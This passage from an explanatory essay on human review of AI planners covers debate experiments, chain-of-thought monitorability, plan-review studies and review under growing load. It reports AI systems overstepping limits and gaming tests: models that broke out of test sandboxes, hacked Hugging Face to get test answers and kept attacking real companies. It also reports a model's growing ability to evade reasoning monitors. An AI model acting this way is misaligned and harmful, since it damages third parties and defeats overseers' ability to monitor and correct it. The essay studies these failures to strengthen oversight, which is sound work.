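| Little-known developments | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Little-known developments | One consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the second study, both debaters and the consultant were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The debaters had no hidden text, though they presumably knew more about the topics than the judges did. Each made three short arguments and had to defend its assigned side throughout.

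The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but it probably overstates what debate can do. Judges in the debate group started below the 50% that guessing would give, so even random second answers would have improved their score. Their final 57.6% is not far above guessing. The COVID-19 study is better evidence because both groups began at about the same level.

Debate also differs from consultancy in two ways, since the judge hears both sides and each side can answer the other. An experiment could separate these effects by giving judges two independent one-sided arguments with no replies. *Confirmation bias* describes earlier work that found this to be the strongest alternative to debate that it tested. Carro and colleagues didn't include this condition, so their study can't show how much the rebuttals contributed. The two-sided explanations in Palod and colleagues' experiment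 also reduced acceptance of wrong answers without any exchange between opponents. Much of the benefit may come from showing the reviewer a case against the plan.

Debate experiments also guarantee that one side defends the truth. In plan review, the planner and its critic could share a false belief, as the staff at Shell Moerdijk did.

#### Panels of people and panels of AI

Several judges can do better than one if they keep their judgements separate. When Carro and colleagues combined people's votes after a debate, giving more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards. An organisation with several reviewers should probably record each person's decision before they meet.

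Judges' confidence also helped predict whether they were right. After a debate, judges were right 61.3% of the time overall and 74.0% of the time when they reported at least 75% confidence. Confidence is therefore useful for deciding which plans need more checks, but about one in four confident judgements was still wrong.

The results were much less reliable when weaker AI systems acted as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall was not statistically significant. This matters because AI already does a lot of reviewing. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated code changes in a large GitHub dataset received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that took place.

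Adding more copies of the same AI judge doesn't make the review independent. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some of which the researchers had instructed to hold false beliefs, 16.5% of outvoted judges with the right answer gave it up during discussion, while only 8.6% of those with the wrong answer corrected it. In panels of different models, 11.1% of outvoted judges with the right answer gave it up and 27.8% of those with the wrong answer corrected it. An organisation that wants a second AI to check its planner therefore has good reason to choose a different model.

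### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. People or monitoring programs can read it for signs of harmful intentions that the final explanation leaves out. Reading it could improve the reviewer's model of the planner, but only if the written reasoning reflects what determines the planner's actions.

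Palod and colleagues cite research in which models' written reasoning did not faithfully represent how they reached their answers. They also note that major developers appear to show users summaries of the reasoning. An ordinary reviewer may therefore see only a summary of a possibly unfaithful account, while the developer can inspect the original.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that even the original chain of thought had become less reliable as evidence. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found Astra better able to control its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. It concluded that models of this class could evade monitors of written reasoning under adversarial conditions. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*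 quotes the model's documentation as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models.

These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, so they show its capabilities more than its tendencies. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. It also reports that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions, and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

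The fall in flags is encouraging, but it would be weaker evidence if the flags depended on written reasoning, since a model that revealed less would also receive fewer flags. Astra's greater control over what its reasoning reveals is the important finding for a reviewer worried about a patient, dishonest planner, because it makes clean reasoning less useful for telling an honest planner from a dishonest one.

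OpenAI still monitors chains of thought and says that preserving its ability to do so is a core research goal, but it also says the results show the need for ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly. They were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that people couldn't read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

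### Ranking the channels by independence

The table ranks the main channels from most to least independent of the planner. The order depends partly on how an organisation sets them up.

| Channel | What the planner controls | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Measurements that reach the reviewer directly | Nothing about the content, unless it can tamper with the sensors or choose what they record | Accident investigations support Leveson's case for direct sensor input. The experiments on explanation and debate did not test it. |
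| 2. Tests that the reviewer designs | Its behaviour during the test | They can expose errors, but simple, predictable tests missed many wrong programs after training had targeted similar tests. |
| 3. A second AI with its own information | Nothing directly, though the two may share training and errors | Debate modestly improved human judgements in two recent studies. Results with weaker AI judges were mixed. |
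| 4. Sources that the planner cites | Which sources the reviewer sees | Sources reduced reliance on wrong answers in one large experiment. |
| 5. The planner's internals | The computations, but not which ones the reviewer examines | Researchers can sometimes detect hidden steps or planted flaws, but one probe failed on a model that had learned to mislead during training. |
| 6. The planner's written reasoning | All of the text, to the extent that it can control its reasoning | It can be useful evidence about the planner, but OpenAI found it less reliable with Astra than with an earlier model. |
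| 7. The planner's explanation of its plan | All of the content | It reliably increases acceptance. Evidence that it helps people reject bad answers is weak, except when it includes the case against them. |

A more independent channel isn't always more useful, since the planner's written reasoning might reveal a goal that a rain gauge couldn't. The engineer can also use the planner's explanation to decide what to measure, such as whether the river can carry 12 units an hour, as the planner claims.

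That makes the explanation a source of claims to test, which is safer than treating it as a reason to approve. The engineer still has to decide independently where to look for dangers that the planner leaves out, such as the one to the campers.

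## Whether reviewers learn in time that their model is wrong

Reviewers will sometimes approve bad plans, whichever of the three views is right. People who hope for agreement expect the reviewer's process model to catch up with the planner. Those who prefer a written model expect monitoring to expose its errors, and those who rely on trust need a bad planner to give itself away while the stakes are low. In each case, someone has to discover the error before the harm becomes irreversible, which requires:

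time for a sign of the error to appear + time until someone takes it in + time to decide + time for the halt to work < time until the harm is irreversible

Suppose the engineer at the reservoir approves a release that is too large for the river, and water will enter the first houses after 90 minutes. A gauge downstream shows the unexpected rise after 20 minutes, but the engineer checks it only once an hour. Deciding what to do takes 10 minutes and closing the gates takes 15. In the worst case, the gates close after 105 minutes, which is too late. An alarm on the gauge would cut this to about 45 minutes if the engineer believed the alarm.

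### Mode confusion and Air France 447

Pilots get much of their feedback within seconds, yet they can still lose track of what their automation is doing. In mode confusion, a person believes the automation is in one mode when it is in another, and so expects the wrong behaviour. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied mode confusion in automated cockpits in the 1990s. The pilot who selected a lower altitude on the approach to Bangalore probably had this problem.

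Automation can change mode without a command, for instance when an aircraft reaches a set altitude, so the pilot may have no reason to look for a change. Two modes can also produce the same behaviour for a while. If the reservoir's planner switched from flood protection to saving water, the engineer might see nothing unusual until the two aims required different releases.

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot had disconnected. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. To recover, the crew needed to lower the nose. They had a little over four minutes. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but French investigators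 concluded that the crew never identified the stall.

The stall warning was also misleading. By design, it ignored readings at very low speeds as invalid, so it stopped while the aircraft was still deeply stalled. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

In terms of the method France and Thomas applied to this accident, the crew had a wrong belief about the aircraft's state and did not update it. The pilot may also have been wrong about how the aircraft would behave, since the flight computers normally prevent a stall but had switched to a mode without that protection.

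This was a hard case, because the instruments had disagreed and the crew had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude. Most plan reviewers will also have more than four minutes. But the crew had a loud warning and strong reason to work out what was wrong, and they still misunderstood the situation. A signal can therefore reach a controller without correcting the controller's process model.

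### Users who review an agent's plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied people in a position closer to the engineer's. In a simulation, 248 people used an AI agent for six everyday tasks. The agent, which ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

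Three of the plans were correct and three had flaws. In the currency task, for example, the plan put both of the transactions the user wanted into one step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it would leave out the second transaction. A tutorial had explained the required format.

The table gives the share of people who trusted each plan in the two groups that couldn't edit it, calculated from the published scores. It also compares results when people had no part in the work with results when they could intervene at both stages.

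| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result, no involvement | Correct result, involvement at both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 84% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card debt | Flawed | 84% | 78% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 94% | 44% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 96% | 95% | 82% |
| Book flights | Correct | 85% | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% | 22% |

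On average, people trusted the flawed plans and the correct plans equally often, about 87% of the time. They could barely tell good plans from bad by reading them, even though the tasks were ordinary and they had the information to check. He et al. suspect that the plans' clear, logical structure made them look plausible.

Letting people intervene helped with some tasks and hurt others. Editing fixed a few of the currency exchanges but damaged correct plans, most clearly for the alarms. Across the six tasks, 54% of results were correct without involvement and 56% with involvement at both stages. Involvement also increased mental effort and lowered people's confidence, without making their trust more accurate.

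For the trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but during execution the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When people could check each action but not edit the plan, correct results rose from 6% to 23%. Seeing the agent's choice helped some of them, but most still let the wrong itinerary through.

The official trust score slightly understates how well participants judged the plans. It counts anyone who trusted the credit card plan as mistaken, although that plan usually worked, and anyone who trusted the Japan plan as right, although it usually failed. The currency task gives clearer evidence, because its plan failed every time when nobody could edit it, yet 84% of people trusted it. The participants were crowd workers with only a few pence at stake on each task, and the agent was weak by 2026 standards. A better planner would make fewer mistakes, but those would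 probably be harder to spot.

### Updates that break what the reviewer has learned

A reviewer's accurate model of a planner can become wrong when developers install a better version. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor whose AI predicts which patients will return to hospital. The AI is right 95% of the time, and she learns that she can trust it with elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98%, but the new version makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she keeps trusting its predictions for them.

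In a game that tested this problem, people and an AI called Marvin labelled objects as defective or not. The true labels were random, so players couldn't learn the task itself, only which kinds of objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares. Accepting Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Players could instead have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing.

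Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. Some players got an update compatible with what they had learned, in which Marvin failed only on some of the objects it had failed on before, such as small blue squares. Others got an incompatible update, in which Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously got right. The compatible update improved the team's performance, but the incompatible one lowered it below the level people reached with the old Marvin. Performance then recovered only as players learned the new pattern of errors.

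A better adviser can reduce earnings this much because accepting a wrong answer loses four times what accepting a right one earns. Someone who has learned the old pattern perfectly accepts 80 of every 100 answers, all of them right, and earns $3.20. If all 15 errors after the update fall among those 80 answers, the same rule earns 65 × 4 cents and loses 15 × 16 cents, for a net of 20 cents.

Players found out after every round whether they had been right, which is close to ideal feedback. An engineer who sees one serious storm a year might need decades to relearn a planner's weaknesses, and developers could replace the planner many times in that time.

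Developers can measure the problem before they release an update. Bansal and colleagues define compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. When they used more data to retrain programs that predict reoffending, loan default and death in hospital, the new versions were more accurate, but average compatibility ranged from only 40% to 76%. Penalizing new errors during training raised compatibility, at first with little loss of accuracy and then with more. If the loss of accuracy would be too great, Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* recommends explaining to users how the system has changed.

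The penalty works only if developers know which of the old version's answers were right. They know this for loans that borrowers have already repaid, but not for many of a superhuman planner's decisions. They could instead penalise every departure from the old version, but that would also preserve its mistakes.

The controls around a reviewer can also go out of date. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci and colleagues describe what happens when a developer gives its staff a new coding agent before adjusting the monitoring. The alert thresholds still suit the previous model, so the safeguards immediately fall behind the agent's abilities. The reviewer may take the absence of alerts as evidence that the agent is behaving well.

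### Review under a growing load

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes that each engineer completed. The company reached this goal in the tenth month. By the end of the study, AI had written about 90% of the proposed changes. The number of proposed changes had grown 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

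| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per reviewer | – | 2.0 times as many |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that a person approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Changes that an AI reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, and their extra work consisted of approvals without comment. But there were so many more changes that these figures imply roughly nine times as many went without any human review. Late in the period, the company began approving some changes automatically.

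A reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so the fall in comments is only indirect evidence of weaker review. The share of changes that undid earlier ones did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. The measures also depend on somebody noticing the fault, so a company whose people look at less of its code may undo fewer changes for that reason alone.

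The company measured success by the number of completed changes, which did not reflect any of the shift in review. Managers who watched only that number could have kept believing that people checked the code as before. This is one company with generous AI budgets, so the size of the shift may not be typical.

Carlucci and colleagues' analysis helps explain why a reviewer who finds a problem may still act too late. One delay they identify in developers' published accounts is a 30-minute wait for monitoring results, which is long given how fast an agent works. In one of their scenarios, safety staff order an agent to stop after it has already produced something harmful. The warning may have waited in a queue, or the staff may have understood it at once but needed approval to act. The public documents name someone who can expand an agent's deployment but nobody who can reduce it. Companies may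 have given someone that authority without saying so, but if they haven't, the decision to reduce deployment could take longest when it is most urgent.

Carlucci and colleagues also describe a slower decline. Staff grant exceptions to permissions, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same review requirements as the volume of work grows. Each decision is reasonable but weakens oversight. This pattern is also drawn from documents alone, but one part of it fits the software company's records, which show that the volume of work outgrew human review.

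### Two test environments that weren't sealed

In 2026, Anthropic used hacking exercises to measure what its Claude models could do. The exercises were supposed to take place in a closed simulation, and *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the models' instructions also described a simulation with no internet access. Everyone involved started out believing this, but the environment, which a third party provided, was connected to the public internet. Models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

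Another company's disclosure prompted the correction. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) refers to OpenAI's announcement on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of a test environment. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, Anthropic started to search its own records on 23 July, suspended all such tests that day, and had found all three incidents by 24 July. The search took about a day, but the earliest incident dated from April, so evidence of it had been in the records for at least 12 weeks.

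The organisations' own defences did little to shorten that time. IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* reports that two of them had not detected the activity and that Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. An internal research model and Claude Opus 4.7 each concluded that their target was real long before Anthropic did. The research model then stopped, but Claude Opus 4.7 continued. Staff could have learned of the error much earlier if the models had had a way to raise an alarm and had used it.

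Occasional spot checks would probably have missed the incidents. Anthropic reported six affected runs among the 141,006 it reviewed (Willison, 2026). A random check of 1% of the runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a check of 10% about a 47% chance. Anthropic found them quickly because it examined every run and, after OpenAI's announcement, knew what to look for.

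OpenAI's staff had also believed that their test environment was isolated, but their models broke out and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to get the test's answers. OpenAI later reported that the attack took place on 11–13 July and that it had connected its own agents with the attack on 20 July. By then, Hugging Face had already noticed the attack and made it public, which helped keep OpenAI's delay to about a week, much shorter than Anthropic's.

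Both accounts come from the companies responsible, and neither can include undiscovered incidents, so the typical delay may be longer than in these two cases. Better attention to existing records would have helped the AI companies, because in both cases a sign of the error existed well before the people in charge recognized it. The Moerdijk plant needed new measurements instead, because its reactors had too few sensors to show the hotspots.

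### Stopping when a prediction fails

Before each step of a plan, the planner can record what it expects to observe afterwards. A separate program or person then compares this prediction with the result and stops the plan if the two differ.

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent that tests its model of a game while playing. The games come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. The agent writes a program that represents its beliefs about the game, checks that the program reproduces everything it has seen so far, and then uses the program to plan. An executor runs each planned action in both the program and the real game, compares the predicted screen with the actual one, and stops at the first difference. The agent is then supposed to repair its model before it goes on.

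The agent completed 15 of the 25 public games with the language model GPT-5.5 and eight with GPT-5.4. Both sets of runs used the executor, so the scores don't show how much the stopping rule contributed. The agent also had direct access to the game and could bypass the executor, although it was instructed to treat a failed prediction as an error to fix. The executor should be outside the planner's control when a plan has real consequences.

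At the reservoir, the planner could predict that the first hour's release would raise the river by 10 centimetres at the downstream gauge. The engineer should write down a prediction too. If the engineer expects 20 centimetres and the gauge shows 19, the planner's model of the river is probably the wrong one, and the engineer has learned this from a small release.

Real measurements are noisier than a game screen, so the engineer has to allow some difference between predicted and measured values. If a correct prediction falls outside the permitted range 5% of the time, a sound plan with 20 steps has a 64% chance of at least one needless halt. Widening the range until only one correct prediction in 1,000 fell outside it would cut that chance to 2%, but would also hide more real errors. Operators who get many false alarms will want to widen the range, much as the staff at Moerdijk came to see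 alarms as a normal part of restarting.

The engineer should also choose which quantities the planner has to predict, because a planner that chose them itself could limit itself to predictions that are sure to come true. Even a demanding set of predictions tests only the planner's model of the world, not its goal.

### Watching the assumptions

Another approach is to look for changes that would make an approval unsafe, before anything goes wrong. Process plants commonly use leaks as a leading indicator, or early sign, of danger. Leveson argues that leaks would not have revealed the rising risk before the major process accidents of recent decades. She proposes indicators based on the assumptions that made the design safe, because she thinks most accidents follow a change in those assumptions. Analysts list the assumptions during the hazard analysis, and staff then watch for signs that one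 no longer holds.

The table applies her idea to some of the cases.

| Case | Assumption | Sign that it no longer holds |
|---|---|---|
| Shell Moerdijk | Ethylbenzene does not react with the catalyst | The catalyst's composition changes |
| The Marvin game | The AI still fails on the same kinds of objects | Developers install a new version |
| The software company | People examine changes closely enough to find faults | The share of changes with human comments falls |
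| Anthropic's tests | Models cannot reach the internet | A routine attempt to connect from inside succeeds |
| The reservoir | The river can carry 12 units an hour | The river runs higher than the survey predicts at a known flow |

Most of these signs take little effort to check, and a reviewer can notice any of them without understanding the planner's reasoning. They could also appear before the reviewer approves the next plan, which is an advantage over a failed prediction.

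Hindsight makes the method look easier than it is. An analyst who didn't know which assumption would fail would have to list many, and most of the indicators would never give a warning. Staff tend to delete rules that never give a warning, according to Carlucci and colleagues, so somebody has to be responsible for each indicator and know what to do when it changes, such as withdrawing a standing permission until the engineers have surveyed the river again.

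A check can also confirm less than people think. Rodionov ran early versions of his agent in a container meant to be isolated and hid the name of the game from it. Later audits found that the container still had internet access and that the agent could work out the name. In one run, it appears to have downloaded outside material about the game. Checking only the prompt would have seemed to confirm that the agent had no outside help.

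### Harm that feedback can't catch in time

Failed predictions and assumption-based indicators don't help much when harm takes a long time to appear. Refrigerators that used chlorofluorocarbons cooled food as predicted for decades before anyone linked the gases to ozone damage. An engineer can ask the planner to predict effects that would appear before the harm, such as small movements in a bank that might slide next year. But this works only if people know, or can find out from an independent source, how the harm would develop.

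When harm is irreversible from the start, reviewers learn that their prediction failed only after the loss. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model released software that 15 real systems downloaded within an hour. Halting the model afterwards would not have undone the downloads. Similarly, if a gate opens all at once, closing it does not undo the first wave.

Reviewers of such plans have to correct their model before approval, using a simulation or a smaller trial. An engineer who opens a gate slightly learns how the river responds to a small release, but may learn nothing about a bank that slides only when the water level drops quickly. A successful trial can therefore leave the engineer more confident but still wrong about the risk of a slide.

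Harm that the measurements don't cover can continue indefinitely without triggering a halt. The river could sweep away people camping beside it, and every gauge reading would still match the prediction. Assumption-based indicators have the same gap, because staff can't monitor an assumption that nobody has stated. Outsiders can help by asking about things the reviewers take for granted, as den Hollander recommended after Moerdijk, but they may overlook some assumptions too.

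Training can make these gaps more dangerous. If developers reward a planner for completing plans without a halt, it will tend to favour plans whose harm appears late or where nobody is measuring it. The reviewer would then see fewer halts and could easily conclude that the planner had become safer.
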